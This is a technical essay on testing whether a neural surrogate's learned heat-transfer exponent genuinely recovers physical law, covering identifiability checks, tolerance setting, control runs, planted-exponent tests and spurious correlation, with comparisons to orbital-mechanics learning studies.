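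The Q₁₀ experiments kept the correct formula and changed the network's inputs, whereas *To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) used incorrect formulas. Its models predict river flow from rainfall by simulating how water moves through a series of stores, such as soil and groundwater. Each day, an LSTM, a network that retains information about earlier weather, sets the parameters that control how fast the stores drain.

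Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared a conventional model with two deliberately poor ones. One had a single store. The other, which they called "NonSense", sent rain through the slow groundwater stores before it reached the soil. They scored the predictions for 669 British river basins by the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than the average flow. The median scores were:

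| Model structure | Fixed parameters | Parameters set by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single store | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The network without any stores scored 0.87. When a network controlled the structures, the single store did slightly better than the conventional structure, and the nonsensical structure beat the conventional model with fixed parameters in 60% of the basins. Accuracy was therefore almost useless for choosing between the structures.

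Agreement with a known physical quantity wasn't a much better test. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the water level in each model's soil store with independent estimates of soil moisture that the models had not been trained on. The median correlation was 0.86 for the conventional hybrid, 0.85 for the NonSense hybrid and 0.82 for the single store. Rain and evaporation largely determine soil moisture, and every version receives both as inputs. A match is evidence that a model represents soil correctly only if a wrong model would have failed to produce it.

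Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, followed this up with artificial data that include an exponent. They generated river flow from a single store that drains at a rate proportional to the stored water raised to the power 1.2. A network controlling a model with the correct structure recovered the 1.2 and kept it nearly constant, although the network could vary the exponent daily. When they added an unnecessary threshold to the model, the network set the threshold to zero and still found the right exponent.

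With the wrong structures, the parameters changed continually. For example, in a model whose store drained in direct proportion to its contents, the network slowed the drainage at low flow and sped it up at high flow, which imitated the effect of the missing exponent. All the structures fit the river data almost equally well, so Álvarez Chaves and colleagues use entropy to measure how much the network's internal states vary, and compare the result with that of a network that has no stores. High variation can show that the network is compensating for the equations, although in real basins the ranking of the structures changed from one river to the next.

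This is the best evidence here that training can recover a true exponent, but the conditions were favourable. The data had no noise, and the network could affect the prediction only through the store's parameters. In the reactor surrogate, α is the same at every moment, so any compensation has to take place in the many other weights and can't show up as drift in α.

### A network whose exponents are its function

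One way to avoid the problem is to build a network only from power laws. DimNet, which Lingnan Lin and colleagues developed with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a network for dimensionless quantities such as Re and Nu. After training, users can convert it to an explicit power-law-like formula with different exponents in different regions of the data.

A simple network shows how this is possible. If a ReLU network receives ln Re and ln Pr and predicts ln Nu, each of its linear pieces has the form

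$$\ln Nu = a + b \ln Re + c \ln Pr$$

which is the power law Nu = e^a Re^b Pr^c. The exponent b is the local exponent everywhere in that region. No decoder or normalisation comes after it, so nothing remains that could compensate. The individual weights may still differ between two trained networks, but if the networks make the same predictions, the exponents in the converted formula are the same.

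In *A neural-network approach to develop algebraic correlations for heat transfer*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2022) demonstrated DimNet on simulated friction factors for smooth pipes and on measurements of boiling refrigerants. For the boiling study, they trained it on 7,349 measurements for 16 refrigerants in tubes with small internal fins, and its predicted heat-transfer coefficients were off by 13.8% on average. *A general model for flow boiling heat transfer in microfin tubes* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes this study more fully.

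Because the conversion is exact, the exponents describe the network correctly, but they can still be wrong for the fluid if two inputs varied together in the data or the measurements cover too narrow a range. DimNet also needs data on the coefficient it predicts, whereas the reactor surrogate has to infer heat transfer from temperatures in a whole plant. But a designer could use a component like this for the exchangers alone and calculate the rest of the plant with an ordinary energy balance.

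### Checking a trainable exponent

For a surrogate like the one for the reactor, three checks can establish whether α means what its name implies. The cheapest comes first.

**Training from several starting values of α shows whether the final value depends on the start.** Values of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, each with several sets of random weights, are enough. The learning rate matters too. *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* (2025) describes a hybrid in which Q₁₀ started at 0.5, so that it would have to increase, and had a learning rate 100 times that of the other parameters. With a very low rate, α may stay near its starting value simply because training ended. In the reactor surrogate's second round of training, the rate for the message-passing layers started at 0.00005 and declined over 500 passes through the data. With Adam, a common optimiser, one update typically changes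 a parameter by at most about the learning rate. If each pass was a single update, α could have moved by only about 0.013.

If the final values differ while the forecasts are equally good, the data don't determine α. *A Physics–ML Multi-Fidelity Strategy for Earth System Model Parameter Optimization* (2026) reports that 17 optimisation runs, differing only in their starting guesses for the parameters, reproduced the target statistics without exactly recovering the parameters that had generated those statistics. Similar final values are less conclusive, because the models may share a wrong assumption, such as a missing wall or a shifted flow scale. Van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026), in *When Everyone Can Build a Model*, argue that disagreement between well-fitting models is strong evidence that the data leave a question open, while agreement is only weak evidence that they settle it.

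One way to check the exponent is to fix α at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, retrain all the other parameters from scratch for each value, and compare the losses. Changing α in a finished model and measuring the increase in loss isn't a substitute, because the other weights have already adapted to the old value. The fixed value should apply to the exchanger edges in all three layers, or the exponents that are still trainable can compensate.

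Statisticians call the full version of this check a profile likelihood. Loman and Baker use it to find a 95% confidence interval, which contains the parameter values whose best achievable log-likelihood is within about 1.92 of the maximum. The data can determine the parameter if the profile has a narrow peak, but not if it is flat. The 1.92 threshold assumes a correct model of the measurement noise. A surrogate trained on a noise-free simulator has no such model, because its errors come from imperfect training and are similar from one second to the next. A more practical threshold is the variation in loss between repeated trainings with the same α. Five repeats at each of the three values would take fifteen trainings.

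The total loss may hide a real difference, because most of it comes from other parts of the plant. Comparing errors separately at the exchanger nodes, in runs where the flows change, is more likely to reveal it. In the published flow-change scenario, equation 8 raises the conductance between the secondary and tertiary loops by 31% with α at 0.6, by 43% at 0.8 and by 57% at 1.0 (again with a lower bound of zero). If the forecasts are equally good in all three cases, either another part of the network is compensating for the change in α, or the temperatures in that scenario barely depend on the conductance. In both cases, the trained value of α would not be evidence that the model had recovered the law.

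A clear minimum near 0.8 would show that an exponent near 0.8 fits the data best, given the rest of the architecture. A minimum near 0.87 would be harder to interpret, because the flow scale, the equal film constants and the missing wall term could all have shifted it. Adding a wall term and repeating the check would show how much of the shift its absence caused.

**Compare α with the exponent measured from the predictions.** For the exchanger between the primary and secondary loops, sweep both flows together. At each steady state, the conductance follows from the predicted temperatures:

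$$UA = \frac{\dot m\,c_p\,(T_{in}-T_{out})}{T_{hot}-T_{cold}}$$

UA is the heat given up by the primary water divided by the difference between the average temperatures of the exchanger's two sides. The surrogate predicts the two sides as separate nodes. The slope of ln UA against ln ṁ is an exponent that can be compared with α once α is converted to an exponent on actual flow. The same calculation on SAM's output gives the reference value, which includes the effects of the wall and of changing water temperature.

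Reading the exponent this way requires accurate temperatures. With 5 kW crossing the exchanger at 0.14 kg/s, the primary water cools by about 8.5 °C. An error of 1 °C in that drop changes the conductance by 12%. Over a doubling of flow, that changes the exponent by about 0.16, more than twice the gap between 0.8 and 0.87. Using higher power and several flow rates reduces the error in the exponent.

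If the measured exponent is close to SAM's but the converted α isn't, the surrogate responds correctly to flow and its other parts are compensating for α. If both are near 0.87 while SAM's is 0.8, α describes the surrogate well, but the surrogate hasn't recovered the correlation. If all three agree, α is at least a fair summary of the response, and the designers can then change the exponent in the simulator and see whether α changes to match.

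## Setting a tolerance and running controls

An exponent of 0.87 can be close enough to 0.8 for one purpose and too far off for another. The analyst should therefore base the tolerance on the error in heat transfer that the surrogate's users can accept, and set it before seeing the result. Control runs are also necessary, because an exponent can fall within any tolerance for reasons unrelated to heat transfer.

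### What an exponent error does to h

Suppose a surrogate and its reference law give the same h at one flow, but their exponents differ by δ. At R times that flow, their values of h differ by a factor of R^δ. For exponents of 0.87 and 0.8, the factor is 2^0.07 = 1.05 over a twofold range of flow and 15^0.07 = 1.21 over the reactor facility's fifteenfold range (0.01 to 0.15 kg/s). If an exchanger passes a fixed amount of heat across a temperature difference of 10 °C, a conductance that is 5% too high makes the predicted difference about 0.5 °C too small, and one that is 21% too high makes it about 1.7 °C too small.

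The same calculation in reverse gives the tolerance. If users can accept a relative error e in h over a flow range R, the exponent may be off by

$$\delta_{max} = \frac{\ln(1+e)}{\ln R}$$

| Acceptable error in h | Tolerance, twofold range | Tolerance, fifteenfold range |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.018 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.035 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.067 |

A controller that keeps the flow between 0.07 and 0.14 kg/s and can accept a 10% error in h could use an exponent of 0.87. A study of pumps slowing to a fifteenth of their flow could not, even with a 20% allowance. (The tolerances roughly double if the two laws agree in the middle of the range, because the error is then split between the two ends.)

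### How precisely data fix a slope

To fit an exponent to measured values of h, analysts usually draw a least-squares line through a plot of ln h against ln flow. The standard error of its slope is

$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{s_x\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s_x = \frac{\ln R}{\sqrt{12}}$$

where σ is the scatter of ln h about the line, n the number of points and s_x the standard deviation of ln flow. The second formula assumes flows spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With 10% noise and 30 points, the standard error is 0.09 over a twofold range and 0.023 over a fifteenfold one. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a fitted slope of 0.87 would mean anything from 0.69 to 1.05 in the narrow range and from 0.82 to 0.92 in the wide one. Distinguishing 0.87 from 0.8 over a twofold range takes about 200 points. Going from a twofold to a fourfold range halves the standard error, which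 would otherwise require four times as many points.

This formula assumes independent errors, but a trained network's errors at neighbouring flows are nearly the same. Sampling 300 flows instead of 30 therefore gives a smoother curve with the same bias.

### Errors in the flow readings

Noise in h makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it. Random errors in the flow readings flatten the slope, because they spread the points sideways. Statisticians call this attenuation:

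$$\beta_{fit} = \beta\,\frac{s_x^2}{s_x^2+\sigma_x^2}$$

Here σ_x is the standard deviation of the relative flow error. With a 5% error over a twofold range, an exponent of 0.8 becomes 0.8 × 0.0400/0.0425, or about 0.75. Over a fifteenfold range it stays at 0.80. More data won't remove the bias, though an analyst who knows σ_x can correct for it. A meter that always reads 5% high doesn't bias the exponent, since it multiplies every flow by the same factor.

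Attenuation can't explain the reactor surrogate's 0.87. It lowers exponents, and in the SAM round of training the flows were exact.

The bias changes direction if h comes from an energy balance that uses the same flow reading. A reading 5% too high then makes h 5% too high, which moves the point along a line of slope 1. In the twofold example, the fitted exponent would be 0.81 instead of 0.75.

### Repeated trainings

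Suppose five training runs, identical except for their random starting weights, give exponents of 0.75, 0.79, 0.81, 0.83 and 0.87. Someone who ran only one of them could report an overestimate (0.87) or an almost perfect recovery (0.81). The mean is 0.81, with a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.87. A claim that training recovers the law has to hold for the whole set, although an operator who will use one particular network needs that network's own exponent.

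Repeats with different starting weights don't show how much the result depends on the training data, because they all use the same data. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (Kostanian and Beklaryan, 2026) fits a model of how students learn and forget to the records of 25,000 learners, with a separate forgetting rate for each of 39 topics. The rates had a correlation of 0.834 with topic difficulty. The standard deviation over five trainings was only 0.006, but the 95% interval from resampling the topics ran from 0.63 to 0.93. For the reactor surrogate, the equivalent would be to retrain on random selections of whole trajectories, since successive seconds of one trajectory are far from independent.

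The supplement to *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (2026), for example, has three snapshots of each network but resamples whole networks, which gives an effective sample size of 36. It also shows how pooling groups can inflate a correlation. Across three physical systems, the error in a recovered parameter had a correlation of 0.80 with a measure of misfit, but that figure came mostly from differences between the systems, and the correlation within systems was 0.68. Pooling the reactor's two exchangers could have a similar effect. If one is smaller and also runs at lower flows, a line fitted to both sets of points would partly reflect the difference in size.

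### Match, mismatch or unresolved

The result is a match if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, a mismatch if the whole interval lies outside it, and unresolved otherwise. The five training runs above would match 0.8 with a tolerance of 0.07 but would be unresolved with a tolerance of 0.035.

People often use a weaker rule and count a result as agreement if it doesn't differ significantly from the reference. Poor data make a match easier to obtain under that rule. For example, the slope of 0.87 from 30 points over a twofold range doesn't differ significantly from the reference value of 0.8, or from 0.7 or 1.0.

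Yan, Xu and Yao (2026), in *Equal-response probing with replicate calibration identifies scaling relations from noisy observations*, test whether two dimensionless inputs can be merged into a single power-law product. Their test has the same three outcomes. They set their tolerances in advance, at 4° for changes in the direction of the response on a logarithmic plot and 5% for scatter around a single curve, and estimated the noise by evaluating the same points repeatedly. For friction in rough pipes, they found that only the Reynolds number mattered in laminar flow and only the relative roughness in very fast flow. In between, the direction varied by 10.1°, more than the tolerance, so no single product could replace the two inputs. The noise in all eight of their physical examples was low enough for a verdict, but they had added it artificially, and noise in real measurements may be harder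 to handle.

### One tolerance for the exchangers and the heater

Almukhametov and colleagues describe 0.87 as within approximately 10% of 0.8, a tolerance of 0.08. The table shows the results of applying this and two other tolerances to all their exponents.

| Learned exponent | Error in h over a fifteenfold range | Within 0.05? | Within 0.08? | Within 0.12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 (exchangers) | +21% | no | yes | yes |
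| 0.76 (heater, upper end) | −10% | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.69 (heater, lower end) | −26% | no | no | yes |

The designers' reading of the two components requires accepting the exchanger value, 0.87, and rejecting the upper heater value, 0.76. No symmetric tolerance around 0.8 can do both, because 0.76 is closer to 0.8 than 0.87 is. Even the middle of the heater range, 0.725, is only slightly farther from 0.8 than the exchanger value.

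Their physical reasons, such as buoyancy near the hot rods, are still worth testing. The gap between the exchanger and heater exponents, 0.11 to 0.18, is larger than most of the individual deviations from 0.8, so it might be real even if neither value is accurate. But physical explanations are easy to find after the fact. For example, someone could just as easily attribute the exchangers' 0.87 to the behaviour of real water in smooth pipes, which SAM does not include.

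A further run could test each of their explanations. If buoyancy lowers the heater exponent, the exponent should rise towards 0.8 when SAM uses only its turbulent correlation in the chamber. If the cause is the assumption of a uniform flow rate, using the simulated local velocity near the rods in equation 7 should also raise the exponent towards 0.8. The designers could test the effect of averaging by replacing the rods' average temperature with their surface temperature. In each case, the change in the exponent would have to exceed its spread across repeated trainings.

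### A band of allowed exponents

Sometimes theory supports a range of exponents instead of a single value. Ünal, Ertunç and colleagues (2026), in *Order of Magnitude Analysis and Data-Based Physics-Informed Symbolic Regression*, used such ranges in a search for a formula for the pressure drop in rough pipes. They first estimated from the equations of turbulent flow how steeply the pressure drop can depend on four quantities, then calculated each candidate formula's local exponents over a grid of conditions. The scoring rules were:

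| Quantity | Requirement for its local exponent |
|---|---|
| Velocity | 1.0 to 2.4 at Reynolds numbers from 10⁴ to 10⁶, and within 0.01 of 2 from 10⁶ to 10⁹ |
| Roughness | no lower than −0.1 |
| Viscosity | never negative |
| Density | as close to 1 as possible |

The allowed velocity exponent runs from 1, where viscous drag makes the pressure drop proportional to velocity, to slightly above 2, the value for fully rough flow. In the formula that Ünal and colleagues chose, the exponent stays between about 1.7 and 2.2 up to a Reynolds number of 10⁶. A candidate's physics score is its worst score on the four requirements, so a good velocity exponent can't offset a wrong dependence on roughness.

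Satisfying these bands is weak evidence of accuracy. The standard Haaland formula's error on the data was eight to ten times as large as the errors of the four shortlisted formulas, but its physics score was 0.155 and theirs were 0.154 to 0.178 (lower is better).

Ünal and colleagues also state looser limits that the scoring doesn't use. Their analysis put the density exponent between 0.7 and 1, but they raised the upper limit to 1.4 after seeing a fitted formula reach 1.3, so the wider range can't be used to test that formula.

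For the heater in the reactor surrogate, a range of expected exponents would be more suitable than a single value. With SAM's default settings, the local exponent in the heater could be anywhere from zero, where natural convection dominates, to 0.8. The learned exponents of 0.69 to 0.76 fall within this range, but so would most plausible results.

### Three inexpensive controls

A control run repeats the procedure in a case where the right answer is known or where there is nothing to find.

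The easiest control is to measure the exponent of an untrained model, repeating this for several sets of random weights. If the result is near 0.8, the architecture or the initial value produced it, and training may have contributed nothing. If the exponent is a trainable parameter, you only need to look up its initial value.

Training on shuffled data removes only the relation between flow and heat transfer. For the reactor surrogate, equation 7 receives the flow from a different trajectory, while the rest of the model keeps the true flows. Shuffling all the flows would also disrupt heat transport along the pipes, which might be enough to make the surrogate fail. With the flow shuffled only in equation 7, training should push α towards zero, the value at which the equation ignores flow. If α still ends near 0.87, that value didn't come from the effect of flow on heat transfer.

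When the exponent is measured by a sweep and an energy balance, shuffled data should give an exponent of 1. If the predicted temperatures don't depend on the flow, the h calculated from them is proportional to ṁ. A surrogate that responds too weakly to flow can therefore give an exponent between 0.8 and 1, which someone might mistake for a near match.

The third control is a plain regression on the same data. The analyst calculates the conductance from SAM's temperatures during steady periods, then fits ln UA against ln flow, with water temperature as a second input. If the regression also gives 0.87, the surrogate has reproduced a feature of the data, but if it gives 0.8, the surrogate introduced the error. If this two-input regression recovers the exponent as well as the surrogate does, that recovery is not evidence that the surrogate has a special ability to learn physics.

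The last two controls each changed the conclusion of Kostanian and Beklaryan. Their model's forgetting rates had a correlation of 0.83 with topic difficulty, but this doesn't show that the model had learned something about forgetting. When they shuffled the order of each student's answers, which destroys any information about forgetting over time, the correlation in that run only fell from 0.845 to 0.829. A parameter of a much older and simpler model had a correlation of 0.795 with difficulty. The forgetting rates correlate with difficulty because, in their equations, the forgetting rate directly affects the predicted share of correct answers during steady practice, so training can use it to represent difficulty. With one forgetting rate for all topics, the model's predictions were just as accurate.

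They also checked whether the shuffle control could detect a real effect. In their first set of artificial data, it couldn't, because a model with the true forgetting rates predicted the answers barely better than one with the rates assigned to the wrong topics. They then chose conditions in which forgetting was visible. The correlation between fitted and true rates, adjusted for difficulty, was 0.40 with the original order and 0.03 after shuffling.

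The same check for the reactor needs no training. It compares the exchanger temperatures from two SAM runs, one with an exponent of 0.6 and one with 0.8. If the temperatures differ by less than the surrogate's error, about 1 °C after a minute, its forecasts are probably too inaccurate to reveal the exponent.

### Planted exponents

A planted exponent is one that the analyst changes in the simulator to see whether the surrogate's exponent changes with it. For the reactor, the analyst generates the training data three times, with exponents of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in SAM's exchanger correlation, and trains new surrogates on each set.

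The coefficient has to change along with the exponent. At a Reynolds number of 6,300, reducing the exponent alone from 0.8 to 0.6 would make h almost six times smaller, and the surrogate would be modeling a different plant. Replacing the coefficient of 0.023 with 0.132 for the exponent of 0.6, and with 0.0040 for 1.0, keeps h the same at that Reynolds number. All other settings, including the starting value of α, should be identical in the three cases. Ideally, whoever measures the learned exponents doesn't know which data each surrogate was trained on.

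The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers.

| Planted 0.6 | Planted 0.8 | Planted 1.0 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.99 | The surrogate recovers the exponent. |
| 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.07 | It follows the exponent with a constant offset of 0.07. |
| 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 | Most of the value comes from something other than the planted exponent. |

The second and third rows are identical at a planted exponent of 0.8, the only case that Almukhametov and colleagues report. In the second row, a learned exponent of 0.87 would be good evidence that the surrogate had learned from SAM's correlation, and the designers could subtract the offset. In the third, it would be near 0.8 mostly by luck. Five trainings for each planted value are enough to tell the two rows apart. If repeated trainings vary by 0.045, as in the earlier example, the slope of learned against planted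 exponents has a standard error of about 0.07, and the slopes in the two rows are 1.0 and 0.2.

Changing the planted exponent is the strongest control because it directly tests whether the learned exponent changes with it. Each of the other controls rules out only one or two alternative explanations, and somebody has to think of those first. If the learned exponent came from a starting value of 0.8, a bias in the architecture or a designer's preference for a famous number, it would stay the same when the planted one changed. The result also shows the size of the surrogate's systematic error, which no comparison at a single value can do.

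Kostanian and Beklaryan also ran this kind of test. They kept the students' real practice schedules but simulated the answers, with the same forgetting rate for every topic. The fitted rates still had a correlation of 0.72 with difficulty. When the true rates varied independently of difficulty, the fitted rates had a correlation of 0.69 with difficulty and only 0.18 with the true rates.

Behavioural modellers call such tests parameter-recovery studies. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), which models how travellers adapt to experience, generated 100 artificial datasets from known parameters and compared its estimates with those parameters. It goes too far in saying that successful recovery supports the claim that the model's assumptions hold for real data, since the artificial data came from the model itself. Recovering exponents planted in SAM likewise can't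 show that SAM is right about the plant.

Exponents may be harder to recover than other parameters. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) tested models of how people infer each other's values and found that the three exponent parameters were generally the least reliable. For two of them, the correlation between the true and recovered exponents was below 0.4.

The test is needed even when the surrogate predicts accurately. *Vid2Sid* (2026) compares methods for estimating the physical parameters of a simulated robot finger. General-purpose optimisers often found values that predicted unseen motion well but were far from the true ones, with average parameter errors of 28% to 58%. The paper's own method had an average error of 8.7%.

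The accuracy of a recovered parameter also depends on how it is extracted. In *A Stability-Aware Frozen Euler Autoencoder for Physics-Informed Tracking in Continuum Mechanics (SAFE-PIT-CM)* (2026), a pretrained network's estimates of the diffusion coefficients in new simulations were less accurate than guessing the average coefficient every time. Fitting a new model to each simulation recovered the coefficients almost exactly.

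### The diameter on both axes

A plain regression can also give a false match, especially if the data come from pipes of different sizes. The Nusselt number hD/k and the Reynolds number uD/ν both contain the diameter, D, so both tend to be large in wide pipes whatever h is. Suppose that h has nothing to do with the flow, that h, u and D vary independently, and that the fluid's properties are constant. Then

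$$\ln Nu = \ln h + \ln D + \text{const}, \qquad \ln Re = \ln u + \ln D + \text{const}$$

The least-squares slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of ln Re. Only ln D appears in both, so

$$\beta_{fit} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ln D)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ln D) + \mathrm{Var}(\ln u)}$$

If the variance of ln D is four times that of ln u, the slope is 0.8. Ordinary data can meet this condition, for example with speeds of 1 to 3 m/s and tube diameters of 5 to 45 mm, both spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If ln h varies as much as ln u, the correlation coefficient is also 0.8. The plot would look like a noisy confirmation of Dittus-Boelter even though the flow had no effect on h.

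Statisticians have known about this problem since Karl Pearson described it in 1897. Kenney (1982), in *Beware of spurious self‐correlations!*, showed that it is worst when the shared variable varies much more than the others, and that logarithmic plots make it worse for ratios and products, which include the dimensionless numbers that people usually plot on logarithmic axes. Mahmood and Siddiqui (1980), in *Spurious Correlation in Dimensional Analysis*, had already noted that dimensional analysis often puts the same variable on both sides, and proposed a measure of the resulting correlation. The warnings have had limited effect. *How reliable are the Powell-Wetherall plot method and the maximum-length approach?* (2018) describes the practice as still very common in ecology and fisheries science, and Kirkby, Bond and Holden (2021) gave further cases in *Some examples of spurious correlation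 in the literature*.

A column in Electronics Cooling demonstrates the effect for heat transfer. Its author drew random values of h between 1 and 10, used three speeds and a wide range of diameters, and set all fluid properties to 1. The resulting fit was Nu = 1.67 Re^0.97, although a plot of h against diameter at each speed showed no trend. The column also includes an argument by D. Wilkie about natural convection. Nu contains the length of the object and the Rayleigh number contains its cube, so varying the length alone produces a slope of 1/3, which is also the exponent of the classical law for turbulent convection.

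Shared variables can also affect automated searches for dimensionless laws. Cheng and colleagues describe earlier methods that identify groups of variables by mutual information. This measure also increases when the response and the group share a variable. For example, Nu and Re both contain the diameter, so a wide range of diameters makes them informative about each other.

Shuffling the values of h among the data points, recalculating Nu and fitting again gives the slope that the shared variable imposes. If the shuffled data also give about 0.8, the original slope is no evidence for the law. Fitting ln h against ln u and ln D as separate inputs then shows whether h follows the law, because for a given fluid Dittus-Boelter predicts exponents of 0.8 on speed and −0.2 on diameter, while unrelated values of h give zero for both. The reactor surrogate avoids this problem because α applies to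 mass flow in equipment of fixed size, but a surrogate trained on exchangers of different sizes would need the check.

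## Testing whether the match reflects a learned mechanism

A surrogate can pass all the checks so far without using the Dittus-Boelter relation to calculate anything. The table of fifty values from the first section has the right slope, and recalculating it with an exponent of 0.6 would change the slope to match. Almukhametov and colleagues claim more than a correct slope. When they write of learning "beyond trajectory fitting", they mean that the surrogate uses the physics to calculate its temperatures.

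### The argument from match to mechanism

In full, the argument is:

1. The surrogate's exponent is close to the one in the correlation.
2. A model that had merely fitted the temperature curves would not have such an exponent.
3. So the surrogate has learned the correlation.

Even if the exponents match, the conclusion depends on the claim about mere curve fitting. That claim is questionable whether or not the data determine the exponent.

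If the data follow the correlation, every model that predicts them accurately has the right exponent, including those that only fit a curve. For example, if a model's h is within 1% of the correlation's at both ends of a tenfold range of flow, its average exponent is within ln(1.01/0.99)/ln 10, or about 0.009, of 0.8, whether the model is a formula, a table or a network. An exponent from a sweep is calculated from the predictions alone, so within the range where the predicted h has already been checked, a match gives no information beyond the model's accuracy.

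If the data do not determine the exponent, models with other exponents would have predicted the temperatures equally well, so accuracy does not explain why training arrived at this one. The cause may have been the architecture, the starting value or chance, all of which also affect a curve fitter. If training is equally likely to leave α anywhere between 0.4 and 1.2, chance alone puts it within 0.08 of 0.8 one time in five.

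In *Learning from learning machines*, Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues (2021) make the same point about simple models that scientists derive from trained networks: "Matching a response is not equivalent to matching the mechanism".

### The best reply

A defender of the surrogate can answer that most real cases fall between these two. Some exponents fit the temperatures better than others, but the temperatures don't determine a single one, and the training loss has no term for h. To bring α close to 0.8, training has to infer the rate of heat exchange from temperatures. If α also follows an exponent set in the simulator, its value must come largely from the data, which the forecast errors alone don't show.

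As a rough calculation, suppose that α either reflects the simulator's exponent, with a standard deviation of 0.045 between trainings, or is unrelated to it and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 1.2. A match to within 0.08 has a probability of about 92% in the first case and 20% in the second, so it multiplies the odds that α reflects the simulator's exponent by about 4.6. Three independent matches, at planted exponents of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, multiply the odds by about 100.

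The reply is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the designers draw. It establishes where the value of α came from, but not what the rest of the network does with it. Even if α follows the planted exponent, other weights could also carry part of the response to flow.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Planetary motion is a convenient test case for this question because the law is known and orbits take little compute to simulate. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. The 109-million-parameter model predicted the next positions with an R² above 0.9999.

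They then tested whether the transformer had learned Newton's law, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to both masses and to 1/r², where r is the distance between them. They first trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Then they trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions in each of five samples. The five formulas were all different, and none was Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and three didn't include the distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law in every sample.

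The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, because the orbits contain little information about the planets' masses. A light planet follows nearly the same path around a heavy sun whatever its mass, so the mass shows up only in the sun's slight wobble. Jupiter moves our sun by about 0.005 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), and the transformer received positions in bins almost three times as wide. That could explain why the masses in the formulas are wrong, but not why the distances are missing.

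Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They took networks trained to predict legal moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had errors but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true boards. The networks had learned only as much about the board as predicting legal moves required. A surrogate trained on temperatures may likewise represent heat transfer only as well as predicting those temperatures requires.

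These results show that nearly perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a recoverable law, which is a reason to doubt that the reactor surrogate's accurate forecasts imply learned physics. But they also give some support to the premise about curve fitting, since the transformer was a curve fitter and failed to match 1/r². A match would have been impressive for the transformer, but the reactor surrogate had an easier task because equation 7 already contained a power law.

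### A reply: the inputs decide which law appears

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the transformer's failure to its design. Each position bin started as a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins were unrelated until training connected them. In the released model, the best linear fit for predicting a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only about 0.86. A network that represents position this imprecisely can hardly calculate distances, let alone their inverse squares.

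They trained new transformers on simpler data, elliptical orbits around a fixed sun, and gave them continuous coordinates. They also added noise to the past positions during training so that the transformers learned to handle their own errors in long forecasts. Then they varied how many past positions the transformers could use.

To find out what the networks represented, they used linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, fitted to reproduce a known quantity. They probed for the gravitational force and for the shape of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes:

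| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. Given only two positions, it has too little information to fit an ellipse and represents the force instead. The networks with longer histories predicted more accurately, even though they represented Newton's law less well. Liu and colleagues show that the failure isn't a general limitation of transformers, but their result also confirms that accuracy is a poor guide to mechanism.

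The high score for the force is less surprising than it looks. For a short time step Δt, the position r and the acceleration a satisfy

$$r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,r(t) - r(t-\Delta t) + a(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The acceleration is therefore close to a weighted sum of the two input positions and the predicted one. A linear probe can read it from any layer that carries all three, even if the network never calculates a force from the distance to the sun. The probes also recovered the magnitude of the force, which isn't a weighted sum of positions, so this can't explain the whole score. But part of the score may again reflect only how accurately the network predicts positions.

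### Gravitation from a network with a place for forces

An older study had already recovered Newton's law of gravitation, with much more help from its model's design. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph neural network on 30 years of motion of the sun, the planets and the larger moons (31 bodies). An edge connected each pair of bodies, and a learned function calculated the interaction along it. The model made the interactions equal and opposite, added them up for each body and divided the sum by a trainable number to get the body's acceleration. These steps build in Newton's second and third laws, so the learned function had to act as a force and the trainable number as a mass.

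Symbolic regression on the edge function gave the correct formula, with a force proportional to both masses and to 1/r². Lemos and colleagues then replaced the edge function with this formula and refitted the masses, and the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits over the three years held out of training more accurately than the network it came from.

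Some masses remained poorly determined. Mercury and Venus have no moons and pull only weakly on the other bodies, so their masses barely affect the data. Similarly, a heat exchanger's conductance is hard to determine when it hardly changes the measured temperatures.

The structure of both this network and the reactor surrogate reflects known physics, but this network had more left to learn. Its edge function for gravity could have taken almost any dependence on distance, so finding 1/r² is evidence about the form of the law as well as its exponent. In the reactor surrogate, equation 7 left only the exponent open. Lemos and colleagues still say they could not have recovered the law without the built-in assumptions.

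The same substitution could be tried in the reactor surrogate by replacing the learned conductance with SAM's correlation and a term for the metal wall, retraining the rest and comparing the forecasts. If the forecasts improved, the learned conductance was probably an imperfect version of the correlation. If they got worse, it had also been representing something else.

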